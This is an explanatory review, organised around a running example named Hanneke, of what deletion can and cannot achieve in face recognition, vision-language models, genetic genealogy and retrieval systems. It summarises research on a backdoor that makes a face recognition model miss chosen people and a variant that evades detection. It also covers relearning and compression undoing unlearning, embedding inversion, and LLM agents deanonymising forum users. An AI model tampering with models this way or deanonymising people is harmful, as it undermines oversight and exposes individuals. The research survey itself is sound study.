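Hanneke also has to give the operator a set of photographs from different occasions. Somebody who has few photographs, or who wants to be forgotten because the operator holds too many, may be unable or unwilling to do this. *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only one photograph when a person asks to be forgotten. But the developer must have stored a summary of that person's training images beforehand, so the method would not help somebody who was never in the training data. The paper also tests it on models that estimate age or facial attributes, not on models that match faces, and gives no formal guarantee.

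The operator must check that the photographs show the person who is asking. Otherwise somebody could send in pictures of Hanneke and stop the door at her workplace from recognising her. Checking usually means collecting more data. The US senator Marsha Blackburn (2025) objected in a letter to PimEyes that its opt-out form asks for government-issued proof of identity, so people have to hand over sensitive information to protect it.

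### People who do not want to be found

Blackburn wrote to PimEyes because activists had used it to identify at least 20 US immigration officers from pictures. In the letter, she accepts face search by trained police but not by the public. Residents of the women's shelter in the earlier example have similar reasons for not wanting strangers to find them. But a method that hides them could also hide a suspect from a police search. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) shows that someone who controls a face recognition model can make it miss chosen people while its accuracy on others barely changes. The paper presents this as an attack, which has much the same result as unlinking but differs in who authorised it.

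The harm from a missed match depends on how the model is used. At a passport gate, a forgotten person's face would not match their passport, so the gate would refuse them and an officer would have to check the document. This mainly inconveniences the person who asked to be forgotten. In a search against a list of wanted people, a missed match raises no alarm and the person walks past. An aid agency checking for people who enrol twice would likewise miss a forgotten person's second enrolment.

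The objection is therefore strongest against altering an encoder shared by many organisations, because the change would affect the passport gate and the police search as well as the public search engine. It is much weaker if the search engine alters only its own copy. That protects Hanneke from strangers with a subscription, while the police keep using an unaltered encoder under whatever rules apply to them.

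The police would still have to make sure that nobody had altered their copy. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* describes a way to detect its own attack, then a variant that evades that method. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (2024) acknowledges that tampering is difficult to rule out, and proposes running a second model alongside the first and comparing their embeddings. A person missing from one model's matches would stand out, unless somebody had altered both models in the same way. This check would also defeat legitimate unlinking, since any operator that runs an unaltered encoder next to the altered one can recognise Hanneke again.

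## Can a language model be made to forget a person's attributes?

The developer's second model answers questions about pictures, so a stranger could show it a photograph of Hanneke and ask when she was born. She may therefore want the model to stop giving out particular facts about her, especially ones she cannot change.

Training teaches a language model to predict the next word. If the developer trains it on the sentence "Hanneke Vos was born on 14 March 1987", the weights shift so that the date becomes a likely continuation of her name. To answer who was born on that day, the model must make the opposite prediction, from the date to the name. A vision-language model also has a network that turns pictures into embeddings, which the language part uses alongside the words, so a picture of her face can take the place of her name. A scanned contract or a question about her brother can lead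 to the same date. These predictions share some weights but not all, so an update that blocks one can leave the others almost unchanged.

### A test with sixty invented people

Sun and colleagues built IDUnlearn-Bench to measure how many routes to a person's attributes survive unlearning. They invented 60 people and gave each one 25 attributes and about 24 pictures, including faces, fingerprints and documents. They trained six vision-language models on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people, then made each model forget either one person or five.

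The test has 4,860 further questions, 81 per person, in the four families described earlier. For each person, 42 questions ask for an attribute, given a name, face or fingerprint. Another 22 ask for the name, given an attribute or a document, sometimes with the name masked. Eight ask whether two pieces of evidence belong to the same person, and nine go through a friend or relative. The training data contained no reverse lookups, masked documents, matching questions or combined clues.

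The team compared seven methods, including gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation. MMUnlearner, the most selective, finds the weights that matter most for the people being forgotten and updates only those. It can update the language part of the model, the vision part or both. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with about four billion weights, answered correctly when the team made it forget five people.

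| Model | Forgotten: attributes | Forgotten: names | Forgotten: matching | Forgotten: through relations | Retained: attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the profiles | 10.48 | 20.91 | 0.00 | 24.44 | 9.52 |
| Trained on all 60 people | 98.57 | 70.00 | 100.00 | 71.11 | 100.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.67 | 62.73 | 100.00 | 64.44 | 99.39 |
| MMUnlearner, language part | 44.76 | 49.09 | 100.00 | 75.56 | 93.68 |
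| R2MU | 12.38 | 20.91 | 0.00 | 24.44 | 9.09 |

MMUnlearner more than halved direct recall of the forgotten people's attributes and kept most of what the model had learned about everybody else. But the model still answered questions that went through a relation about as well as before. Its accuracy on them rose from 71.11% to 75.56%, which is only two more correct answers out of 45. When the team updated the vision part of the model instead, accuracy on those questions fell to 48.89%, but direct recall was slightly higher, at 50.48%.

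R2MU returned the scores for the people to be forgotten almost exactly to their level before training. It did the same to the scores for the 55 people the model was supposed to remember, so the developer would have lost all the profiles. R2MU was designed for text-only models, and the team had to convert the picture questions into text to use it, which may explain part of the damage.

Some of the answers through relations may be legitimate, because if Hanneke's friend stays in the training data, the friend's records can mention the friendship too. A model trained only on the retained people would show how much of the 75.56% comes from such records. The team trained such a model for use in negative preference optimisation, but its results tables compare the methods only with the untrained model and the model trained on everybody.

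The matching scores are harder to interpret because the right answer is always yes. LLaVA-1.5-7B, another of the six models, answered yes to all 480 matching questions before it had seen any of the profiles, so Sun and colleagues exclude the LLaVA models from their conclusions about matching. They also warn that forgetting can increase the risk of linking, because MMUnlearner raised the matching score for forgotten people on the smallest Qwen model from 42.5% to between 70% and 92.5%. But the score for retained people also rose, from 34% to between 54% and 74%, so the method may just have made the model more likely to say yes. Testing it on pairs of pictures showing different people would show whether that happened.

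The evidence on separate routes is stronger. After MMUnlearner updated the language part of the smallest Qwen model, asking by name still recovered 24.64% of the attributes that the model had previously given correctly, asking by fingerprint recovered 40.58%, and asking by face recovered 55.07%. At least one of the three worked for 71.01% of the attributes, so an auditor who asked only by name would greatly overestimate how much the model had forgotten.

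How much a model forgets also depends on the direction of the question. For facts that Qwen3-VL-4B had originally answered in both directions, the altered model still gave the attribute when asked about the person in 40% of cases, and still gave the person when asked about the attribute in all of them. LLaVA-1.5-7B showed the opposite pattern and could no longer give the person from the attribute in any case. Hanneke's developer would have to test both directions on its own model.

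A method can also remove too much. Updating the vision part of LLaVA-1.5-7B cut its score for answers through relations to 13.33%, far below the 62.22% it reached before seeing the profiles. A score that low can itself reveal that someone requested a removal, which is the Streisand effect described earlier.

In 16 of 20 comparisons, Sun and colleagues found that more information survived when a model had to forget five people than when it had to forget one. They conclude that tests with one person understate the problem. On Qwen3-VL-4B, however, forgetting one person also reduced recall of retained people's attributes more, to 68.64%, compared with 93.68% after forgetting five.

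### Which attributes survive, and which can anyone guess?

Sun and colleagues also counted how often each attribute survived. They used the three variants of MMUnlearner on five models, with five forgotten people for each combination, or 75 cases per attribute. They counted an attribute as recovered if any route returned it.

| Attribute | Recovered | Cases out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 100.00% | 75 |
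| Medication | 98.67% | 74 |
| Nationality | 82.67% | 62 |
| Date of birth | 41.33% | 31 |
| Address | 32.00% | 24 |
| ID number | 30.67% | 23 |

They conclude that shared attributes survive more often than unique ones, because continued training on the retained people reinforces the common answers. But a model can guess an attribute correctly by luck when it has few possible values. If a model chose between two genders at random on three separate routes, at least one answer would be correct 87.5% of the time. A first name or a face also usually reveals gender. The scoring rule accepts any response that contains the correct answer, so "female" would count as recovering "male".

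Medication can also often be guessed, because 41 of the 60 profiles list "None". A model that always gave that answer would be right for 68% of the people without retaining anything about any of them. A surname such as Schmidt similarly suggests a nationality. The high percentages at the top of the table are therefore weak evidence that the model kept facts about these particular people.

The lower percentages are much stronger evidence. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible dates of birth, so guessing cannot explain 31 exact dates out of 75. The ID numbers are even harder to guess. They may also reveal other attributes. The benchmark's example has the 18-digit format of Chinese identity cards, in which digits 7 to 14 give the holder's date of birth, so a developer who removed only the date would have left it inside the number.

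Comparing accuracy on each attribute with the untrained model's would separate guesses from memories, but Sun and colleagues report the untrained model's accuracy only for whole families of questions. Before training, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 10.48% of the attribute questions correctly. With 14 attributes per person in this part of the test, that is about one and a half correct answers each, roughly what a few easy guesses would produce.

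An auditor can also test whether the model has stored a link between the attribute and the person. If the model labels Hanneke as Dutch, the auditor can ask about an invented Dutch-sounding name that appears nowhere in the training data. If the model labels that name as Dutch with equal confidence, it is inferring nationality from the name, and the developer has nothing specific to Hanneke to remove. For a date of birth, a reverse lookup is more informative, because only a model that has stored the link should identify her from the date.

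Whether a forgetting score is good can also depend on the baseline. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, trained models on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They scored birth years by distance, so that an answer 20 or more years off counted as fully forgotten and one ten years off as half forgotten. All the birth years lay between 1975 and 2005, and two random years in that range differ by about ten, so random guessing would score about 50%. Negative preference optimisation scored 55%, which the paper treats as incomplete forgetting, although it is close to the score for random guessing. Gradient ascent could reach 100% because it made the model produce strings such as repeated fives, which a model that had never been trained on the birth years would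 not give as a year.

### How forgotten facts return

Yoon and colleagues' warning that a little further training can bring back forgotten content also holds for personal facts. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PrivUn* with the birth dates and birthplaces of fictitious authors. The original model answered 42.45% of direct questions correctly, and unlearning by gradient ascent cut this to zero. After a little further training, accuracy rose to 26.19%. A model that had never trained on these authors reached only 2.13% after similar further training, so most of the recovered facts must have survived the unlearning.

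The second model is essential to the argument because further training can also teach a model to guess better. In a test on contact details from the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, even the model trained without them reached 13.14% after further training. Xu and colleagues therefore require testers to apply any such training to a reference model as well.

In the Enron test, recall after further training exceeded direct recall by more than 50 percentage points for 15 of 19 unlearning methods. The most resistant method, RMU, changes the model's intermediate calculations instead of only its final answers. With RMU, 18% to 20% of the facts returned, not far above the reference, but the model's score on ordinary questions fell from about 27 to 8. Chen and colleagues found that most of the other methods mainly changed the last layers of the network. Their own method, which also works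 on earlier layers, kept the score on ordinary questions at about 27, but 30% to 34% of the facts returned.

They also found that unlearning spreads to people nobody asked the model to forget. When they ran gradient ascent on a fifth of the contact details, it suppressed direct recall of the rest equally well. The spread depended on how similarly two facts had pushed the weights during training, not on who had written to whom. Hanneke's request could therefore suppress a stranger's facts, and someone else's request could suppress hers, without properly removing either.

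According to *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier work showed that training on small amounts of harmless, loosely related text can move a model back towards its behaviour before unlearning. The paper suggests that unlearning can make answers containing a fact unlikely while leaving the underlying structure intact. A company that bought the developer's model and trained it on its own documents might unintentionally restore Hanneke's date of birth without ever having seen it.

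Newer methods are designed to prevent this. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which leading methods lost more than 88% of their effect. It reports a method that changes parts of the model's internal representations that further training tends to leave alone. With this method, much less of the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge returned, but that is weak evidence that it would work for dates of birth.

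*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) overwrites the fact instead of trying to erase it. The researchers gave an attacker the facts about four of five protected people and trained the model on them again. The fifth person's facts did not return. According to the paper, this is because further training can reverse an attempt to forget but not an overwrite. Five people are a small test, and the method also has a drawback. If the developer overwrites 14 March 1987 with another date, the model will state something false about Hanneke. Xu and colleagues class such replacement as editing and accept it as evidence of removal only when tests also look for traces of the old fact.

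Compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often store each weight with fewer digits so that a model runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. If these are 0.1 apart and unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, compression rounds both numbers to 0.5 and the change disappears. An 8-bit format has 256 values, about 0.006 apart over the same range, so the two weights stay different. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that unlearning methods that try to protect a model's other abilities often make changes too small to survive 4-bit rounding.

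Several 2026 methods aim to make larger or better-placed changes to a model's weights. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent return of forgotten material after 8-bit or 4-bit compression. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that adjusting about 0.1% of the weights made forgetting much more resistant to compression. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the measure of remembered facts fell by about five points after 4-bit compression for a set of books but rose by about nine for news articles.

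Those tests used books, news and hazardous knowledge. For personal facts, compression on its own seems to matter less. When Hu and colleagues compressed their models to 4 bits, the forgetting scores for birth years and insurance numbers changed by at most three points out of 100. But an auditor with full access to the model could still recover many of the facts by examining the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, and compression sometimes made this easier. The same method did no better than chance on a model trained without the facts.

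Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, examined models' internal representations of texts. A simple classifier could still tell from a representation whether the text belonged to the forgotten data, even when tests of the model's answers suggested that unlearning had succeeded. This does not prove that anyone could read a date of birth from the representation, but models that retained more of this information were more vulnerable to attempts to reconstruct the forgotten text. Goel and colleagues suggest using a measure of this retained information to decide when a model should decline to answer, which is a form of output suppression.

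### Filters and suppression while the model is answering

An operator can suppress a fact in a model's output without the developer having to find it in the weights. The operator can instruct the model not to discuss Hanneke, adjust the probabilities of its next words, or check each answer before sending it. The usefulness of suppression then depends on how often it works and whom it protects.

*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system developed at Google. A second language model, the verifier, scores each draft answer against instructions about what the system must not reveal. If the score is too low, the first model receives the verifier's comments and writes a new draft. The weights never change, so the model's other abilities don't get worse.

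The system needs a limit on the number of drafts, and the operator can choose one with a statistical guarantee. Suppose the operator collects 99 sample questions, counts how many drafts each needs before the verifier accepts one, and sorts the counts from lowest to highest. If the 90th count is four, the operator sets the limit at four. For a new question from the same source, the verifier will then accept an answer within four drafts with a probability of at least 90%. If the verifier itself is wrong in up to 5% of cases, and its errors do not depend on the answer, the guarantee drops to 85%.

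If no draft passes, the published procedure returns the best one anyway, so some failures reach the user. An operator worried about Hanneke's privacy could refuse to answer instead. The basic guarantee is an average over questions, so most of the failures could concern one person or one attribute. If somebody keeps rephrasing a question until the model reveals the date, those questions don't come from the same source as the samples. Even if each attempt failed independently no more than 10% of the time, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts could be as high as 65%.

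Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues defend suppression because a model can still infer a removed fact from other data, a point Bogen and colleagues also make. A verifier can block the answer wherever it comes from, and the operator can tell it to block only a name or everything related to a person. Hu and colleagues object that methods which change only the prompt or the choice of words mask information without removing it. Anyone who can run the model without these methods gets the original answers back. Hu and colleagues conclude that such methods do not satisfy the European right to erasure, although lawyers still dispute how that right applies to models.

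The two positions concern different threats. If Hanneke wants to stop strangers from getting her birthday from a public chatbot, a well-tested filter may protect her better than an unlearning method that leaves other ways to extract it. The filter does not protect her from the developer's staff or from a thief who copies the weights, and the operator has to keep it running through every update.

A filter can also block too much. The clerk at her housing association may need her date of birth to process an application, and the assistant can read it in the tenancy file. Xu and colleagues point to research that distinguishes between information a model recalls from training and information it may use from documents supplied with a question. A filter that only checks the answer for the date cannot make this distinction, so the operator would also have to give it the source of the fact and the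 clerk's permissions.

If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The filter then protects Hanneke only from people who use the developer's own service.

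## What can be inferred again after everything has been deleted?

Suppose the housing association erases Hanneke's date of birth from her file and from every index, cache and log, and that no model has stored it. Her file still shows that she began a nursing course in 2005. Of the 200 other tenants who began a course that year, 160 were born in 1986 or 1987. A clerk can therefore estimate an 80% chance that Hanneke was born in one of those years.

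This is a conditional probability, P(T | E), the share of people with evidence E who also have trait T. Without the evidence, and with tenants' ages spread evenly over eighty years, the probability would be 2.5%. Including Hanneke's own date of birth would only move the estimate from 160 out of 200, or 80%, to 161 out of 201, or 80.1%. Deleting her record, retraining a model without it or limiting its influence through differential privacy therefore barely changes the estimate. The estimate combines a clue about Hanneke with a pattern in other people's records, and it remains possible as long as both exist.

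How much an observer can recover depends on what the remaining data are correlated with. Sex, ancestry and approximate age correlate with names, faces, careers and writing style. The exact day of birth correlates with almost nothing, so an observer who has narrowed it to a two-year range still has 730 possible dates. Deleting every copy of an exact birth date therefore does much more to prevent recovery than deleting "female" from a form. But a correct inference about an unchangeable attribute stays correct for life, whereas an inferred address goes out of date when the person moves.

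### Relatives' genomes

Suppose one person in 500 carries a certain genetic variant, and a testing company finds one copy in Hanneke's brother. He inherited it from one of their parents, who had an even chance of passing it to Hanneke too. Her probability of carrying it rises from 0.2% to about 50%, although she has never sent the company a sample.

For common variants, the prediction is more often right but less revealing. Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, studied positions where people's DNA differs by a single letter. When one sibling had two copies of the common letter, and the rarer letter made up at most 20% of copies in the population, they inferred the other sibling's pair correctly 91.9% of the time. Much of that accuracy comes from the base rate. If the rarer letter makes up 10% of copies, 81% of people have two common letters, and knowing that a sibling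 does raises the probability only to about 90%. But the small gains add up over many positions, and a few matches at the more variable ones are enough to confirm that two people are siblings.

More distant relatives can reveal who a person is. In the process *FIGGsolver* describes, investigators upload DNA from a crime scene to a genealogy database, which returns a list of biological relatives. Genealogists build a family tree from the list until they reach a likely candidate, and the police then test that person's DNA. The database finds relatives by looking for stretches of DNA that two people inherited from the same ancestor. According to *Past, Present and Future Perspectives of Forensic Genetics*, these stretches become fewer and shorter as the generations between two people increase.

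*Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches* (Erlich, Shor and colleagues, 2018) used data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests, and projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. The share is high because people have many distant relatives. Suppose Hanneke has 200 relatives at that distance or closer, and each has a 0.5% chance of being in the database. The chance that the database contains none of them is 0.995 to the power of 200, or 37%, so a search finds at least one 63% of the time. If each relative's chance is 2%, a search finds at least one 98% of the time. The review *Assessing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Genetic Data Sets* cites an estimate that 2% coverage gives nearly everybody a third-cousin match.

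A match with a third cousin is not enough to identify Hanneke. The Scientist reported that Erlich's team narrowed more than a million people to about 20 by adding a basic fact such as age. The team estimated that family trees and other demographic data could reduce this to one or two people, according to Science News' *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*. The work is laborious. *Comparison of Algorithms for Kinship Inference Using the Verogen ForenSeq® Kintelligence Kit* reports that a third-cousin match may require investigating more than 150 people and can take upwards of 100 hours. The method is still practical enough for police to use. Euronews (2018) reported at least 13 solved cases between April and August 2018, and *Public preferences for investigative genetic genealogy (IGG) programs* has since put the worldwide total of solved crimes and identified remains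 at over 1,600.

### What 23andMe's customers could withdraw

In 2023 hackers obtained data on 6.9 million customers of 23andMe, a US company that sells home DNA tests. According to the New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, the data included genetic ancestry information in some cases, and parts of it later appeared for sale on the dark web. The company filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, which made its customers' data an asset for creditors to sell. Slashdot's *23andMe Says 15% of Customers Asked To Delete Their Genetic Data* cites the interim chief executive's testimony to Congress that by June, 1.9 million people, about 15% of customers, had asked the company to delete their data. This figure does not show how many deletions the company completed.

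The buyer was TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up. *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the institute received both the data and the saliva samples. It took the name 23andMe Research Institute in July 2025, according to *Attorney General Ellison issues updated consumer alert about 23andMe bankruptcy* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2025). The terms of the sale require it to keep offering deletion, so customers can still have their data erased and their samples destroyed. They can also withdraw permission for research. Fortune reported that the company's website warned it would keep some information to meet legal obligations.

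The 23andMe breach led to two settlements, one with 42 states in July 2026 for $18 million and one with California in October for $6 million. The California settlement still needs court approval and preserves the right to request deletion, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation* (2026). DataRidge, a software vendor, adds in its blog post *23andMe* that the California settlement also ends an appeal over the sale of Californians' genetic data without their affirmative consent.

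Even if the company carried out every deletion request, the people who left would gain little protection from a search for their relatives. If a database covers 2% of a population and 15% of its members leave at random, coverage falls to 1.7%. In the example above, the chance of finding at least one of Hanneke's relatives falls only from 98% to 97%. Deletion also doesn't remove the copies that thieves took in 2023.

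Stanford Law School's *Why AI Cannot Forget Genomic Data* argues that a model trained on genomes can infer traits from the patterns it has learned, without anybody's stored DNA sequence, and that family patterns can persist after a developer removes one person's data. It adds that big technology companies sell underlying models and finished applications as one package, so removing a record from one model does not remove it from every model and application in the package.

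The title overstates the point, though. A model that links a variant to a disease can reveal something about Hanneke only when somebody gives it her genome or a relative's. Erasing her sequence everywhere therefore still protects her if no relative has been tested, but much less once her brother's genome is available.

### What ordinary posts reveal

Language models made it easy to draw similar inferences from text. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab, Vero and colleagues asked models to infer personal attributes from people's online comments. According to the survey *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), the test covered 520 Reddit profiles and eight attributes, including age, sex and place of birth. GPT-4's first guess was right 84.6% of the time. Because human annotators had worked out the reference answers, the survey concludes that models speed up something people could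 already do.

Khan, He and colleagues (2026) tested their system, *GraphProfiler*, on 208 real Reddit users after filtering out comments that stated the answer directly. Using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, it got age right for 80.8% of users and sex for 88.5%, counting an age range as correct if it contained the true value. On invented profiles, it got place of birth right 92% of the time, counting a correct wider area as a match. A simpler method scored higher on the real users it could process, but GraphProfiler also shows which posts led to each answer, typically about 3% of a person's posts. Given only those posts, the model was right 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for the same number of random posts.

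Short texts reveal less. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) gave the language model Kimi K2.6 single chatbot conversations and asked it to infer facts about the user. It scored 50.5 out of 100 for age group, below the 52.8 it would have scored by always naming the most common group. For gender, it scored 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always giving the most common answer. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) found that six leading models misjudged a writer's age when the style was unusual for that age, and that their stated confidence was unreliable. A wrong inference is hard to revoke because there is no stored record for the person to correct or delete.

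An attribute can affect somebody even if the operator never infers it. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) asked three models to recommend posts based only on the text. The models favoured news, which made up 48.7% of posts by people aged 65 and over but only 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24. Their recommendations therefore over-represented older people, although nobody had told the models anyone's age.

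Models can sometimes identify the author of an anonymous text from the text alone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. It gave the right username for 31% of Reddit comments. When it stated a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time. Someone who links an anonymous post about an illness to a named person can then look up other facts about that person.

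Success depended heavily on how much the person had already published. Fable 5.2 identified 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but only 2% of comments by users with none. Hanneke, who seldom writes online, is probably safe from this method. The model identifies prolific writers using what it learned from their own texts, which was not the case for the tenant whose age the clerk estimated. Influence removal might therefore help prolific writers, if a developer could do it, but deleting their posts from the website does not.

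An agent that can search the web does not need to have learned about a person beforehand to identify them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News and asked agents to find the people behind them. The agents identified 226 (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times, and each profile cost $1 to $4. All 338 users had publicly linked their accounts to LinkedIn, so they were easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous.

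A new photograph of Hanneke would likewise give away her sex, race and approximate age, whatever her employer has deleted.

### Does revocation cover inference?

The best argument for leaving inference outside revocation is that the pattern comes from the records of the 160 tenants, so Hanneke has no claim to have it withdrawn. If she did, her brother might need her permission to leave his own sample with a testing company. Her claim would also have no natural limit, since a retrained reference model would make much the same estimate, and so could anyone who knows that students usually start a course at eighteen or nineteen, even without tenant records.

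The opposing case is that if Hanneke asked for deletion so that her landlord would not learn she carries a disease variant, it makes no difference to her whether the landlord reads it in her file or infers it from her brother's. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, count any such inference as a privacy violation because nobody can undo the disclosure once the other party has learned the fact. Lermen and colleagues argue that people who wrote under pseudonyms relied on the effort it would take to identify them. If identifying them now costs a few dollars, deleting a record may change very little in practice. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that conversations with chatbots, combined with other disclosures, may reveal things that users do not expect, so users cannot weigh these risks when deciding what to share.

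The first argument is right about the pattern but wrong that no data about the person are used. Hanneke's posts, her face and the year she began her course are all data about her. An operator can delete that evidence too, or agree not to use it for this purpose. Her brother's genome is the hard case because it describes both of them. The Stanford essay asks whose wish should prevail when one sibling consents and the other wants erasure, and suggests considering privacy rights at the family level.

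The second argument explains why deletion can fall short of what people expect, but it cannot serve as a standard for deletion, because no operator can make Hanneke's age uncorrelated with her career. A rule can still forbid anyone from inferring her age from her career, even when there is nothing left to erase.

### Rules about conduct

Rules on how DNA databases can be used already limit familial searches. The five largest consumer databases held the profiles of an estimated 53 million people in 2025. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention* (January 2025) lists FamilyTreeDNA and GEDmatch as the only consumer genealogy databases that permit police searches, and both let members opt in to being matched in those searches. GEDmatch holds about 2 million profiles. Such rules keep far more profiles out of police searches than the 1.9 million deletion requests to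 23andMe could. However, an opt-in protects only the member who decides, and that member can expose relatives without asking them, as Hanneke's brother could expose her.

Erlich has proposed putting an encrypted signature on each sample to prevent unauthorised use (AFP, 2018). When a company changes hands, rules can also require consent for new uses. The Alaska Department of Law reached a settlement with TTAM that gives 23andMe's Alaskan customers extra protections based on affirmative consent.

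Developers can also train or instruct models to refuse. Desai and colleagues found that Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when they used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they used it through the interface that other companies' software uses. Refusal is therefore technically possible, but a person's protection depends on how the questioner accesses the model.

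Telling an assistant to keep a fact private is not enough either. Huang and colleagues gave assistants a memory that included evidence of a health condition, religion or financial difficulty, and asked them to answer routine messages such as a hotel booking. When instructed to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never stated the sensitive attribute, but a second model, given three guesses for each of five replies, inferred it in 25.2% of cases after subtracting the rate of lucky guesses. For example, a reply might ask for a refrigerator for medical supplies. Asking only whether the room has a refrigerator would meet the same need without revealing the condition.

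Withholding material protects people better than trying to disguise it. Lermen and colleagues recall that the only generally effective defence for supposedly anonymous datasets was not to release them. When Desai and colleagues had a model paraphrase Reddit comments to hide the writers' style, Claude Opus 5.5 still identified 10.4% of the writers, down from 16.8% without paraphrasing. Khan and colleagues' finding makes withholding text more practical, because a person can remove the few posts that reveal an attribute and leave most of the others online. This works only for posts that nobody has copied.

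None of these rules restrains whoever bought the stolen 23andMe data. A customer who had deleted her record before the breach would have been safer from that buyer, who could still infer things about her from any stolen records of her relatives.

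## What has to be deleted when a system looks facts up?

The estimate of Hanneke's age assumed that the housing association had erased every copy of her date of birth. Erasing every copy is difficult even though the association keeps its facts in files rather than in a model's weights, because a system that looks facts up also copies them. Suppose Hanneke applies for a ground-floor flat after an operation and encloses a hospital letter that gives her blood group as O negative. The association adds the letter to her tenancy file, and within a few weeks her blood group is recorded in nine places.

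| Copy | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Source document | The scanned letter in the tenancy file |
| Text chunk | A passage that the system cut from the letter so that it could retrieve it separately |
| Embedding | The list of numbers that the system computed from the passage |
| Index entry | The embedding's place in the search index, with links to similar passages |
| Cached answer | A reply to a clerk's question about the letter, which the system saved in case someone asks again |
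| Summary | The assistant's own note for later conversations, which describes Hanneke as a universal blood donor |
| Log | The clerk's question, the passage and the answer |
| Backup | Last night's copy of everything above |
| Fine-tuning set | Logged conversations that the association exported to train its own model |

If the association deletes only the letter, the other eight copies remain. If it deletes only the index entry, the system creates a new one the next time it indexes the file. A search for "O negative" would miss the summary, which still reveals the blood type to anyone who knows that universal donors have O negative blood. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists shared stores and audit records as other places where such copies end up.

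### Deleting from a vector index

Vector databases usually search a graph that links each embedding to some of its nearest neighbours. A search follows the links towards the embedding of the question. Removing an entry could break paths that lead to other entries, so many databases only mark it as deleted and leave it out of the results. The embedding stays on disk until the operator rebuilds the index.

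In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) tested what an intruder with access to the disk could still read after a deletion. They stored 5,000 Wikipedia passages in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500. Its normal interface no longer returned the deleted entries, but the team read all 500 embeddings from the index file, practically unchanged. The index type they tested in FAISS, a widely used search library, has no delete function. They could not read the files of a third system, Weaviate, but inferred that the embeddings remained because disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. This evidence is weaker, since the database may have recorded the deletions first and cleaned up later.

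A rebuild removes the old embeddings from the live index but does nothing about a backup that somebody copied earlier.

### Turning the numbers back into text

An embedding of a sentence is not inherently safer than an embedding of a face. The best-known method for reversing one, vec2text, uses one model to guess the text from the stolen embedding. A second model then repeatedly embeds the current guess, compares the result with the stolen embedding and corrects the wording. For Hanneke's letter, the first guess might be "the patient's blood was tested", and each correction would bring the text closer to the original. In its strongest reported test, from 2023, the method exactly recovered 92% of texts that were 32 tokens long, or about two dozen words.

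Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the attack on newer commercial services, using 800 health-related prompts of 60 to 80 characters. They recovered 47.4% of the prompts word for word from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, 31.6% from Mistral's service and 14.8% from an older free model. For general prompts, the rate for OpenAI's service was 24.5%. The health prompts were questions that people put to a chatbot, often in stock phrases, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a hospital letter. The attacker must be able to send text to the service but needs no access to its inner workings.

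Chakraborttii and colleagues measured which facts come back. They took the deleted embeddings of 1,000 invented clinical records and counted the exact matches.

| Fact | Recovered |
|---|---|
| Gender | 73.4% |
| Patient's first name | 65.0% |
| Patient's surname | 49.9% |
| Diagnosis | 28.0% |
| Date of birth | 0% |
| Medical record number | 0% |

Guessing would get about half of the genders right, but not half of the surnames. When the team fed the method random numbers instead, none of 200 outputs contained a correct surname. The zeros suggest that embeddings of this kind preserve the subject of a passage better than its exact digits. The tests did not cover blood groups, which are as short as a code but have only eight common values, so a vague reconstruction could be enough to identify one.

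The method did much worse on real medical notes, scoring about 0.005 for word overlap on intensive care notes, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.207 on Wikipedia. Training it on medical text raised the score to 0.232 on the notes the team retained. A thief who fails today can keep the embedding and try again with a better tool, and an unchangeable fact will still be true then.

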